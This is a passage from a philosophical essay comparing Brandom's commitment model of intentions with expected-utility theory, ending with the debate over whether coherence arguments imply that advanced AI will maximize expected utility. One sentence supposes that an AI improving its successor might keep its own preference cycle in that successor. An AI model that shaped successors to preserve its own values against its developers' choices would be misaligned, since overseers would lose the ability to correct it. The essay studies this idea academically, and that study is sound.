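The umbrella example follows the *prudential* pattern. The scorekeeper accepts the inference for people to whom she attributes a preference for staying dry, and she also accepts related inferences about other ways of doing so.

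The necktie example follows the *institutional* pattern. The scorekeeper accepts "I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie" for anyone she believes to be a bank employee, whatever that person prefers. The rule about neckties does not give the employee a family of alternative means to choose from. The bank may also forbid clown costumes or require employees to comb their hair, but those rules do not follow from the one about neckties. An employee can have a reason to wear a necktie without being able to know it, for example if her contract began this morning and nobody has told her.

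The gossip belongs to the *unconditional* pattern, because the scorekeeper accepts the inference for everyone.

"Ought" lets people state that they accept one of these patterns, just as "if" lets them state that they accept an inference about matters of fact. Someone who says "Bank employees ought to wear neckties," for example, is stating that a certain inference is good for bank employees. Brandom presents the three patterns as examples, and there may be others.

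Brandom accuses Gauthier and others who equate rationality with maximizing of reducing every "ought" to the prudential one, which he calls "Humean totalitarianism". He thinks Kantians make the opposite mistake when they accept only the unconditional pattern and deny that wanting something could be a reason unless some duty supports it.

The calculation is the same whether the planner takes off 70 for the loss of the marsh out of fondness or out of duty, so a decision theorist can fairly reply that expected utility does not favour any of the patterns. But the calculation does not include what would make her stop taking off the 70. If she does it because she is fond of wading birds, she will stop when she tires of them. If she gave the town an undertaking, tiring of the birds makes no difference, but the town could release her. If she thinks that nobody should destroy a marsh without good cause,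 neither change would affect the number. Three planners with identical utilities would therefore make the same choice today but might respond quite differently to the same resident tomorrow.

The theorist could write these conditions into the outcomes, for example by giving a separate utility to "the marsh is lost after the town has released me", but she would need to know the planner's reasons to know which outcomes to separate. Brandom's charge therefore holds against expected utility when it is offered as a complete account of reasons, but not when it is used only to represent choices. Leaving out these reasons matters mainly when an agent's goals can change, because the reasons behind a goal determine which considerations should lead the agent to give it up.

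### Challenging a preference

On Brandom's account, the planner who says "I want shorter journeys" licenses inferences from "Only doing X would shorten journeys" to "I shall do X". A resident can challenge this licence in two ways.

The clerk can pick out a single inference: "Only pulling down the primary school will shorten journeys, so I shall pull down the school." She will presumably refuse to draw it. Her refusal does not refute her claim to want shorter journeys, since desires compete and the licence allows for exceptions. But if she also refuses to give up the marsh, the shops' forecourts or a modest sum of money, he may begin to doubt that she wants shorter journeys at all.

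He can also challenge the whole family of inferences by asking why the fact that something shortens journeys should count as a reason to do it. People once treated "There is a comet" as a licence to infer "There will be a disaster", and they gave it up when they found no good reason for it. The planner's licence leads to actions rather than predictions, but she has endorsed it, so people can ask what entitles her to it. Saying that the preference is hers explains why the clerk attributes the licence to her, but it doesn't show that the licence is a good one.

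Experience could count against the inference from comets to disasters, because comets came and went without them, but it can't count against a preference for shorter journeys in the same way. Brandom also allows a scorekeeper to treat someone as having prudential reasons without thinking that they are good reasons, so the clerk might record that the viaduct makes sense given what the planner wants, without questioning whether the planner should want it. On Brandom's account, someone can ask for a reason for a preference, but he says little about what would count as a reason against one.

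### Changing one's mind "essentially without penalty"

Brandom models intending on claiming rather than promising, so the planner can give up an intention "essentially without penalty". Similarly, she wrongs nobody if she changes her claim about the cost of a road from ten million pounds one week to twelve million the next. If she had made a promise, only the person she made it to could release her from it.

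In the marsh challenge, if the planner merely intends to build the road and to protect the marsh, she can drop whichever commitment she likes. But if she promised the residents that she would protect the marsh, she cannot drop that commitment on her own authority. She has to give up the road unless the residents release her from the promise or she finds a way to do both, such as the viaduct.

A commitment that its owner can drop at any time may seem too weak to guide action. Suppose the planner intends to build the road, realizes that she will have to buy the land, does not want to, and gives up the intention. After lunch she takes it up again. Her commitments are consistent at every moment, and the model of claiming does not rule this out.

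Brandom attributes practical commitments only to creatures whose behaviour is largely intelligible, and a reliable agent's intentions normally turn into action when the time comes. If someone behaved like the planner every day, the clerk would soon have no grounds for attributing intentions to her. But to fault a planner who does it once, Brandom would need a further norm against reopening a settled question for no reason. Without that norm, a practical commitment guides action for as long as it lasts, but nothing determines how long it should last, so an agent can abandon a good goal as easily as a bad one.

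*Making It Explicit* introduces commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. One difficulty is that in standard logics of obligation, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but the table shows that the planner often has commitments without entitlement. If her commitment were an obligation to build the road, she would be obliged to do something she was not permitted to do.

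Brandom could reply that the commitment obliges her only to deal with its consequences and with challenges to it, not to build, and that she can always end that obligation by withdrawing. Canale reports that some philosophers object even to this, since a prosecutor who says that the defendant was in Rome has no obligation to infer anything. But the reply works even if the prosecutor draws no conclusions, because if someone asks whether the defendant was in Italy, she can't say no and stand by her claim.

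Laurier would instead relate entitlements to *acknowledgements* of commitments, so that one side of the relation is an attitude rather than another normative status. The clerk could still keep nearly the same table, since the planner openly acknowledges that she intends to build the road. The objection makes the comparison with obligation hard to defend, but it is less of a problem for the practice of challenge and reply.

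### From commitment to action

Brandom explains how commitments lead to action by comparing action with perception. Someone who can recognize red things responds to a red light by acknowledging a commitment to the claim that the light is red. In action, the commitment comes first. She acknowledges a commitment to braking now and responds by braking. Both depend on reliable dispositions that people acquire by training, and Brandom thinks neither is more mysterious than the other.

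He then distinguishes three things that philosophers often run together. Suppose that the planner signs the order for the road.

- She acts *intentionally* if signing is, or results from, acknowledging a commitment to sign. She may do this on a whim.
- She acts *with reasons* if she is entitled to that commitment. She could cite the traffic study, even if she actually signed to please a friend.
- She acts *for reasons* if good reasoning, such as reasoning from the study, is what led her to acknowledge the commitment.

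Davidson held that anyone who acts with an intention acts for a reason. Brandom disagrees, because people can undertake practical commitments without entitlement, just as they can hold beliefs without evidence. He requires only that reasoning *could* have led to the commitment.

The same distinctions apply to withdrawal. The planner who dropped her scheme because reading the traffic study gave her a headache may have withdrawn with reasons, since the study's findings might have justified her, but she did not withdraw for those reasons. To tell whether someone withdrew for reasons, we need to know what caused the withdrawal, and a justification given afterwards does not establish that.

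Brandom explains weakness of will by the difference between "I should", which attributes a commitment to oneself, and "I shall", which acknowledges it. When the planner says that the contractor should finish by June, she attributes a commitment to him. She can do the same to herself by saying, "I should publish the study that counts against my road." If she never goes on to say "I shall publish it", the commitment has no effect on what she does. Brandom can therefore account more easily than Sellars for people who recognize what they ought to do but don't intend to do it. His explanation works only if attributing a commitment to oneself differs from acknowledging it. Fossen defines acknowledging as attributing a commitment to oneself, which would make weakness of will hard to describe. The difference has to lie in the effect on action, as Brandom says.

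Some pragmatists object that this account of action gives too little weight to habit and skill. The account seems to divide an action into a rational part, in which the agent acknowledges a commitment, and a merely reliable response to that commitment. An experienced digger driver adjusts to soft ground from moment to moment without first committing himself to each adjustment, and he learned to do so from other drivers, so his skill is both intelligent and social. The objection has a precedent in John Dewey, who, as Brandom himself recounts in *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back* (2014), criticized philosophers who saw a rule or principle behind every piece of skilful practice.

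Brandom has a partial answer. An action does not need an earlier act of commitment, because acting can itself acknowledge the commitment, and the agent's reasoning can come afterwards, when someone asks for it. This accounts for the driver who can explain why he moved the digger back, but not for adjustments he could never put into words. Brandom can treat those adjustments as part of how the driver carries out his commitment, but his critics think they are part of what makes the driver's behaviour an action.

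Habit also complicates the revision of goals. A planner who has sincerely withdrawn her commitment to building roads, and for good reasons, may keep sketching roundabouts whenever she sees a traffic jam, because withdrawing the commitment does not by itself retrain her.

### Three duties of revision

So far the planner has waited for other people to challenge her. In *Animating Ideas of Idealism*, the lectures that became the opening chapters of *Reason in Philosophy* (2009), Brandom draws on Kant to describe what an agent has to do with her commitments in any case. To take on a commitment is to take on a task, that of fitting it together with all her others. The task has three parts:

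- The *critical* duty is to remove conflicts, either by rejecting the new commitment or by giving up older ones.
- The *ampliative* duty is to draw out the consequences of each commitment, given everything else to which she is committed.
- The *justificatory* duty is to be ready to give reasons for the commitments she acknowledges.

An agent who fulfilled all three duties would have consistent, complete and warranted commitments, which nobody achieves. For Brandom, being rational means always being open to criticism for lacking good reasons, whether or not one usually has them. The duties apply to each person's commitments separately. If I commit myself to driving you to the airport tomorrow morning, I cannot also be entitled to plan on sleeping late, but you can.

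Together the duties amount to a procedure for revising goals. Suppose the planner accepts a new finding that extra traffic will use up half the time her road saves. She works out that a journey will be three minutes shorter instead of six. She is also committed to spending public money only where the benefits exceed the cost, and a three-minute saving does not justify the cost of the road. She can remove the conflict by dropping the road, relaxing her rule about public money or rejecting the finding. She should be able to justify whatever she keeps. Brandom compares the process to breathing, since people take in new commitments and their consequences and then expel what no longer fits.

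Any practical commitment can be challenged, even one to a final end. The end can conflict with another end or turn out to have unacceptable consequences, and someone can ask the agent for reasons for it. An expected-utility maximizer's final ends, by contrast, are fixed.

The procedure does not determine which commitment to give up. Brandom says that when two commitments are incompatible, each is a reason to give up the other, so the conflict by itself favours neither. A planner who cared only about roads could fulfil the critical duty by discarding every commitment that conflicted with building them, including her rule about public money. Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, finds a similar duty in Christine Korsgaard's work, which holds that people also have to integrate their desires. Graves argues that the duty of integration is not sufficient on its own.

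The duty to justify her commitments requires more of the planner than consistency, but she can meet it by citing her other commitments. If these form a closed circle, each supporting the next, she might never find anything to revise on her own. This is a good reason to combine the duties with scorekeeping, because the residents have different commitments and can raise challenges that would not have occurred to her.

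### Losing entitlement and getting it back

In the table, the planner loses her entitlement to the road after the marsh challenge and regains it by proposing a viaduct. Schaefer (2016) argues that the inferential relations central to Brandom's account make such a recovery impossible, and suggests how to modify them.

Applying the relation of incompatibility mechanically shows the difficulty. Suppose that a commitment to taking the road across the marsh rules out entitlement to the claim that the marsh will survive. When the planner adds the viaduct, she is still committed to taking the road across the marsh, so if that commitment was enough to remove her entitlement before, it should be enough now. The match example raises the same problem, since a match inside a Faraday cage may still be in the middle of a strong field.

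Ulf Hlobil and Brandom offer a solution in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), a study of what they call reason relations. They assess whole sets of premises and do not assume that an implication or incompatibility still holds when premises are added. "The road crosses the marsh" can be incompatible with "the marsh survives", while "the road crosses the marsh on a viaduct" is not. The larger set has its own implications, so no rule is needed to restore the entitlement that the smaller set removed.

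They explain both relations in terms of commitment and entitlement. A set of premises implies a conclusion if nobody could be entitled to accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. It is incompatible with a claim if nobody could be entitled to accept them all together. Logical words then make these relations explicit. Writing Γ for a set of premises and |~ for an implication that further premises may defeat, the rule for "if" is:

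Γ |~ (if *A*, then *B*) if and only if Γ, *A* |~ *B*

So the planner may assert "If we build the viaduct, the marsh will survive" when her other premises, together with the premise that the viaduct is built, imply that the marsh will survive. Adding "if", "not" and the other logical words to a language in this way provably does not change which of its original inferences are good. This supports Brandom's view that we use logical words to state relations between reasons that were already there.

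They also reject the usual assumption that drawing one conclusion can never undermine another. Suppose the planner's traffic figures support the conclusions that journeys will be shorter and that people will spend less time in their cars. Once she adds the first to her premises, the second may no longer follow, because people with shorter journeys tend to move further out of town. If reasoning works like this, an agent who fulfils the ampliative duty might have to revise one commitment just because she has worked out what follows from another, without having learned anything new.

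The logic does not determine which material inferences are good. Hlobil and Brandom take the good inferences from the practice of the people who use the language, and those people can be wrong about them.

### When the whole town is wrong

If participants decide which inferences are good, it can seem that whatever everyone accepts is correct. Canale describes a community that infers from certain characteristics that a woman is a witch. No scorekeeper in that community would challenge the inference, so it is hard to see what could make it wrong. Likewise, a whole town might agree that new roads always relieve traffic.

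In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, a reply to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Brandom distinguishes between what people *take* to follow from their claims and what *actually* follows. Every scorekeeper uses this distinction. When the clerk records that the planner thinks her road will relieve traffic, and adds that it will not, he describes her commitments first as she sees them and then in light of what he takes to be the facts. He can do the same for everyone in town, including his own earlier self. People commit themselves to more than they realize, and inquiry is partly meant to discover what else they are committed to.

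The clerk may be wrong too, and someone else can correct him. Fossen accepts that on this view nobody has a final standpoint from which to settle the matter, but denies that criticism needs one. He calls some practices *farcical*, meaning that people merely act as if these practices created genuine commitments and entitlements. A resident could say this of a consultation held after the council had already signed the contract. Even if everyone followed the procedure and kept score correctly, she could still argue that none of it entitled the planner to anything.

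This reply works better for the traffic challenge than for the ends challenge. Brandom holds that most facts do not depend on anybody's attitudes, and that there were facts before anyone could state them. If the whole town is wrong about traffic, the road will fill up and the planner will see from her window something that conflicts with her belief. But normative facts, he says, are not in general prior to our practices. Watching the road won't reveal that the town is wrong to value shorter journeys for their own sake. Someone has to raise the challenge, and others have to recognize it as a good one.

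In later work, Brandom compares the development of norms to the common law, in which judges decide new cases by following earlier ones. A judge presents her decision as finding a rule that was already implicit in the precedents, and her decision then helps determine what the rule is for later judges. A town might develop its idea of a worthwhile road scheme in the same way. It would have to justify each decision in light of earlier ones, and could reinterpret that decision when making later ones.

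Canale objects that courts can do this because institutions support them. Legal rules determine who has to give reasons, which reasons are admissible and who makes the final decision, and the judges who apply these rules did not create them. A planning inquiry is similar, since an inspector eventually rules on whether the planner has met the objections. But nobody has that role when two neighbours disagree over whether shorter journeys are worth having for their own sake, so if Canale is right, their exchange of reasons may never determine what would count as an adequate answer.

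## How preferences yield a utility function, and whether coherence requires one

Decision theorists avoid that difficulty by requiring only that the planner's preferences fit together in certain ways, not that she justify them to her neighbours. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if her preferences meet these conditions, a utility function represents them.

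Some writers on AI, including Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that an agent whose preferences do not fit together in these ways will pursue strategies that lose it something it values. If this *coherence argument* succeeds, any agent capable enough to avoid such losses will behave like an expected-utility maximizer, even if nobody designed it as one.

### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so building a bypass that may or may not shorten journeys is a lottery. (A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry.) Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y if she strictly prefers X, and *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y for the lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Y otherwise. There are four axioms:

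- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, she is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

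An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that, for any two lotteries, she likes one at least as much as the other exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

Completeness rules out a planner who cannot compare a faster road with preserving a marsh, and continuity rules out one who would accept no risk to the marsh, however small, for shorter journeys. Suppose she prefers shorter journeys with the marsh intact to the town as it is, and the town as it is to losing the marsh. Continuity then requires her to accept some small chance of losing the marsh in exchange for shorter journeys. If she treats her commitment to protect the marsh as absolute, she will refuse any such chance, and no ordinary utility function can represent her preferences.

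Independence means that what two lotteries have in common makes no difference to the choice between them. If the planner prefers building to not building, she should still prefer it when there is a one-in-five chance that the minister will overrule her either way. Many people violate this seemingly harmless condition in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. They prefer a million dollars for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which yields a million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

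### Finding the planner's utilities

The usual proof of the theorem shows how to find the utilities, starting from the best and worst outcomes. Suppose that, for the planner, the best is a working bypass that the government pays for, and the worst is a bypass that doesn't work and that the town pays for. These get utilities of 1 and 0. The other two outcomes are a working bypass that the town pays for and the town as it is. For each of them, there is some gamble between the best and worst outcomes that she would like exactly as much. If she is indifferent between a working bypass that the town pays for and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome, that bypass has a utility of 0.8. Suppose that the town as it is has a utility of 0.5.

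She thinks the bypass has a 0.7 chance of working, so building is a lottery with a 0.7 chance of a working bypass and a 0.3 chance of the worst outcome. By independence, she values this lottery the same if the working bypass is replaced with the gamble she likes equally well. Building is therefore as good to her as a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of the best outcome, while leaving the town alone is as good as a 0.5 chance of it. She prefers the larger chance, so she builds.

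If the traffic challenge persuades her that the road has only a 0.5 chance of working, its expected utility falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Leaving the town alone has an expected utility of 0.5, so she now chooses that, although her utilities have not changed. The two options have equal expected utility when the road's chance of working is 0.625.

The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary in these utilities, as they are for temperature in Celsius. The earlier figures, for a planner who was keener on roads, were 60 for a working road, 0 for the town as it is and −40 for a useless road. Adding 40 to each and dividing by 100 gives 1, 0.4 and 0, and every choice stays the same. On either scale, that planner would build at any chance of a working road above 0.4. So a utility of 0.8 doesn't mean that a working bypass is 1.6 times as good as the town as it is, and we can't compare a resident's 0.8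 with the planner's.

Differences between utilities reflect which risks she would take. The step from 0 to 0.5 is larger than the step from 0.5 to 0.8, so she would not risk the town as it is for an even chance of a working bypass. Building has more utility because she prefers it, not the other way around. Once her preferences satisfy the axioms, she is already maximizing expected utility, so advising her to do so adds nothing.

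Suppose the ends challenge now convinces her that short journeys matter less than she thought, and the utility of a working bypass drops from 0.8 to 0.6. At the original 0.7 chance of success, building has an expected utility of 0.42, so she gives it up. Her preferences satisfied the axioms before the consultation and they satisfy them afterwards. The axioms apply to preferences at a single time, so they neither forbid the change nor recommend it. (Whether she would have had a motive to prevent it is a separate question.)

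Decision theorists have a standard rule for revising beliefs. When an agent learns something, she adopts the probabilities she previously had on the supposition that it was true. The basic theory has no such rule for utilities. Because the 0.8 only summarizes which gambles she would accept, she can't defend it by pointing to the calculation, and has to talk about journeys and what they are good for.

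### When any behaviour maximizes something

The theorem also does not specify what counts as an outcome. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. It seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, which violates transitivity. But perhaps it wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. If we count each fruit at each time as a separate outcome, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences.

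The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an extreme example, a robot that does nothing but twitch, which Grace (2021) restates in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. Every twitch then maximizes utility. Because the same construction works for any behaviour, if we know only that an agent maximizes the expectation of some utility function, we know nothing about what it will do.

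We can't solve the problem by banning fine-grained descriptions of outcomes, because some of them are correct. Grace gives the example of a person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She wanted to spend time in Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited her. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses someone who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences look cyclic, but staying at home makes him a coward only if he could have gone mountaineering, so staying at home with that option and staying at home without it are different outcomes to him.

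The philosopher John Broome replies that rationality must limit which differences may count. On his view, two outcomes are distinct only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, treating outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Although it is not reasonable to care, for its own sake, whether the other holiday on offer was Rome or the Alps, it is reasonable to care about being a coward, so the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes.

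Broome used this point against moderate Humeans, who hold that people may prefer anything at all so long as their preferences are consistent. If every difference may count as a difference between outcomes, then every pattern of choice is consistent and the requirement rules nothing out. For it to rule anything out, the Humean has to admit that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

This brings a normative judgment into the theory before any calculation begins. Suppose that the planner prefers the bypass to widening the high street, widening the high street to a bus lane, and the bus lane to the bypass. She might explain that choosing the bypass over a bus lane would slight people without cars, whereas choosing it over a wider high street would not. Most people would accept that as a real difference, but they would not if she said instead that the bypass had come second on one agenda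 and first on the other. We can't use her utilities to decide between these cases, because she has none until someone has decided what the outcomes are. Her neighbours would have to argue about what is worth caring about, as they did over the ends challenge.

Bales thinks the model becomes informative for prediction once we restrict the utility functions that an agent might have, and that we can base the restriction on facts such as how engineers trained a system or a general tendency towards simple goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply to Shah, argues that everything can be modelled as a maximizer, but that if it is a *good idea* to model something that way, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. It is not a good idea to model the twitching robot this way, because nobody could write down its utility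 function without already knowing every twitch.

### A money pump, step by step

The best-known form of the coherence argument is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent with what she started with, but less money.

Cyclic preferences can be ordinary. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When he can't taste a difference, he prefers less sugar. But he can tell one lump from three, and then he prefers the sweeter coffee. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

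The planner's cycle could arise in the same way. The bypass costs slightly more than widening the high street and is faster, and the high street costs slightly more than the bus lane and is faster. She ignores small differences in cost. But between the bypass and the bus lane the difference is too large to ignore, and she prefers the bus lane. Suppose she has no further reason that would make these more than three outcomes, and that each preference is worth more than £1,000 to her. A consultant who charges £1,000 to redraw a plan could then proceed as follows:

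1. She has a plan for the bypass, and pays £1,000 to change it to the bus lane.
2. She pays £1,000 to change the bus lane to the high street.
3. She pays £1,000 to change the high street to the bypass.

She has the plan she started with and £3,000 less, and the consultant can begin again.

An obvious objection is that the planner would see the loss coming. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on an online forum, objects that the argument requires the agent to treat each choice as the last she will ever make. Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the simple version of the argument. If the planner knows about all three offers, she can work backwards. She would accept the last one, so accepting the second would bring her back to the bypass £3,000 poorer. She prefers the bus lane to that, so she stops after the first change and avoids the loss.

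He therefore rearranges the offers. In his *upfront* money pump, she again starts with the bypass and knows everything in advance:

1. The consultant offers to leave her alone with the bypass for £1,000.
2. If she refuses, he offers to change the bypass to the high street for nothing.
3. If she refuses that too, he offers to change the bypass to the bus lane for nothing.

At the last offer she would take the bus lane, because she prefers it to the bypass. At the second offer she would therefore take the high street, because refusing it would leave her with the bus lane, which she likes less. So if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with the high street. She prefers the bypass to the high street even after losing £1,000, so she pays, although she could have kept the bypass for free by refusing all three offers.

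Her decision to pay makes sense given what she would do later, and Gustafsson faults only the preferences that made it sensible. It doesn't matter to him that such consultants are rare, because whether someone is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet.

She might instead resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes she will still prefer the bus lane, so keeping her resolution means choosing against her preference. If she changes her preferences to fit the resolution, she escapes only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which was the point of the argument. He also denies that having adopted a plan is by itself a reason to stick to it.

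A defender of the commitment model might disagree, but would have to add a norm against reopening a settled question for no reason, which Brandom's account lacked. Without that norm, his planner could withdraw each plan in favour of the next and lose £3,000, which is a good argument for adding it.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also fail to maximize expected utility by having no preference where the theory requires one. Let A be the bypass, A+ the bypass with a £50,000 government grant, and B cancelling the road and keeping the marsh. The planner prefers A+ to A, but she can't compare either of them with B. She isn't indifferent between A and B, because if she were, she would prefer A+ to B. No utility function fits her preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ must have a higher utility than A.

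She too can lose money. Suppose she has A+, and someone offers her B in exchange. She has no preference against the trade, so she may accept. He then offers her A in exchange for B, and she may accept that too. If she accepts both offers, she has lost £50,000. But this money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, because she doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what she has.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that this weakness undermines the whole coherence argument. Writers on AI often refer to theorems that supposedly show an agent must either maximize expected utility or pursue a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examines the theorems usually cited and finds that none shows this.

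Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with utility functions and does not concern losses. The same is true of a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the agent's preferences also determine her probabilities. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses from combinations of bets, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking losses with utility functions, because it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximizing expected utility. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

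Thornley then gives a rule that protects an agent with gaps, which is never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the planner will refuse A and keep the marsh. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. It always permits some option, because she would not have made a swap if everything available afterwards were worse than what she gave up. Nor can a permitted option be worse than a forbidden one. A forbidden option is worse than something she gave up, so by transitivity anything worse than the forbidden option would be forbidden too.

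John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, had suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should swap only for something they strictly prefer. This rule stops the money pump, but it can also keep them from reaching a better option. If the planner starts with A and could swap it for B and then B for A+, she will refuse B because she doesn't strictly prefer it to A, so she will never get the grant.

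Some commenters on Thornley's post thought the title was wrong, since the theorems exist and concern coherence in an ordinary sense. He replied that people may call the theorems what they like, but the argument about AI still depends on a theorem that nobody has proved. One of these critics also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Answers included a system that takes a default action whenever its circumstances are unlike those of its training, and one for which comparing everything with everything else would take too many resources.

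Gustafsson replies to the point about expense by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. An agent could then have complete preferences without storing every ranking, just as a calculator can work out any sum someone enters without storing every sum. On this view, the planner has a gap between the bypass and the marsh only if she would still have no ranking after comparing them.

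Gustafsson also tries to turn the weak pump into one that forces a loss. He thinks rational choice depends only on the options that remain, so once the planner has swapped A+ for B, A+ should no longer affect her choice. Taking A at that point therefore can't be irrational. But the two swaps together are plainly irrational, so the first swap must have been the mistake. He concludes that a rational agent with gaps in her preferences must refuse any swap that could lead her to a worse version of what she has, unless it could also lead to something she prefers.

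This precaution is itself exploitable. Let A− be slightly worse than A, and B− slightly worse than B, with no preference between any version of the bypass and any version of the marsh. The planner starts with A+ and knows that these offers are coming:

1. She can take A.
2. If she refuses, she can take A−.
3. If she refuses again, she can take B.
4. If she refuses once more, she can take B− or keep A+.

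She might take B− at the last offer, so she takes B when she can. At the second offer, she might therefore choose either A− or B. Refusing the first offer could leave her with A− and could not get her anything she prefers to A. So she takes A, and loses the £50,000 she would have kept by refusing everything.

Thornley's rule defeats this pump too. A planner who follows it won't take A− after refusing A, or B− after refusing B, so she can safely refuse every offer. The dispute is therefore about whether an option someone has given up may still affect what she does. Gustafsson regards such an option as a sunk cost. Anyone who thinks of intentions as commitments has a reason to side with Thornley, because the planner who gave up the grant for the marsh had settled on the marsh, and none of her preferences count against staying with it.

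The dispute matters less for predictions about AI than it seems to, because Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires. To predict how capable systems will behave, the coherence argument needs the claim that they will in fact ignore options they have turned down. Thornley sees little reason to expect that of a system that could avoid losses by remembering those options.

His rule does narrow the gaps over time. After turning down A+, the planner behaves as though she preferred B to A, and after enough offers an observer might think her preferences were complete. But the preferences she appears to have depend on the order of the offers.

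### How much pressure there is towards coherence

Bales examines the coherence argument as a prediction about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He rejects two of the argument's assumptions: that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, and that such AI will avoid sure losses.

Bales argues that an agent can violate continuity without facing a sure loss. The planner who regards her undertaking as absolute would pay £1,000 to remove a one-in-a-million risk to the marsh, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, but she gets something for her money each time. Gustafsson concedes that this is only "almost" a money pump, though he still thinks it is irrational to pay a fixed price for ever smaller benefits. Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about the money pump for completeness.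 He suspects that it works when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, not to explain how it makes decisions.

Bales argues against the second assumption by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's own preferences are transitive. Boards have kept the practice in a ruthless commercial environment, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages. Protection from money pumps is also less valuable than it sounds, because most real exploitation relies on economic power, threats, fraud or better information, and perfectly coherent preferences don't protect an agent from any of these.

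Coherence also has drawbacks. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than any system can manage. The effort engineers spend on removing cycles from a system's preferences could instead go into teaching it about financial markets. A system that is improving its successor may also have a reason to keep its own cycle. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences must lack one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to get A instead of C, and the original system would regard this as paying for something worse.

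Bales concludes that the risk of being exploited will push AI toward maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations that it is likely to encounter and where someone might exploit it. This is much weaker than the conclusion that AI will be an expected-utility maximizer.

Grace also argues that there is a push toward coherence, partly in answer to Shah's robot. Finding a utility function that fits the robot's twitching doesn't show that the robot is coherent, because coherence depends on its actual preferences. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than he had at $5. Although someone could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence first, the program has a reason to change if it actually prefers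 its user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, but weighs these differently from one choice to the next.

This assumes that preferences are something more than behaviour. Grace illustrates the idea with two couples sitting in cars parked in their driveways. One couple is enjoying each other's company, and the other can't agree where to go because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. Both cars stay parked for now, but the quarrelling couple will probably drive off once they settle their disagreement. Likewise, an agent with conflicting preferences is liable to change in ways that an agent without them is not.

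She expects the change to be modest. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on one value, perhaps twelve, and is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal such as riding dolphins. It will pursue much the same things more effectively because it will waste less effort working against itself. In this sense, she thinks coherence favours goal-directed behaviour.

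Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021; primary author Grace) says that before an agent will reform itself, it has to detect the conflict in its preferences, face a loss large enough to matter, be moved by that prospect to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences. Designers or competitors could do some of this for it. But Grace notes that people still violate independence in Allais's choices, after hundreds of thousands of years in which coherence might have benefited them.

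The pressure also doesn't determine which preferences the agent will end up with. The planner can break her cycle by dropping any one of three preferences, and the threat of losing £1,000 gives her no reason to drop one rather than another. Brandom's duty to remove conflicts between commitments had the same limitation.

### Cycling and changing one's mind

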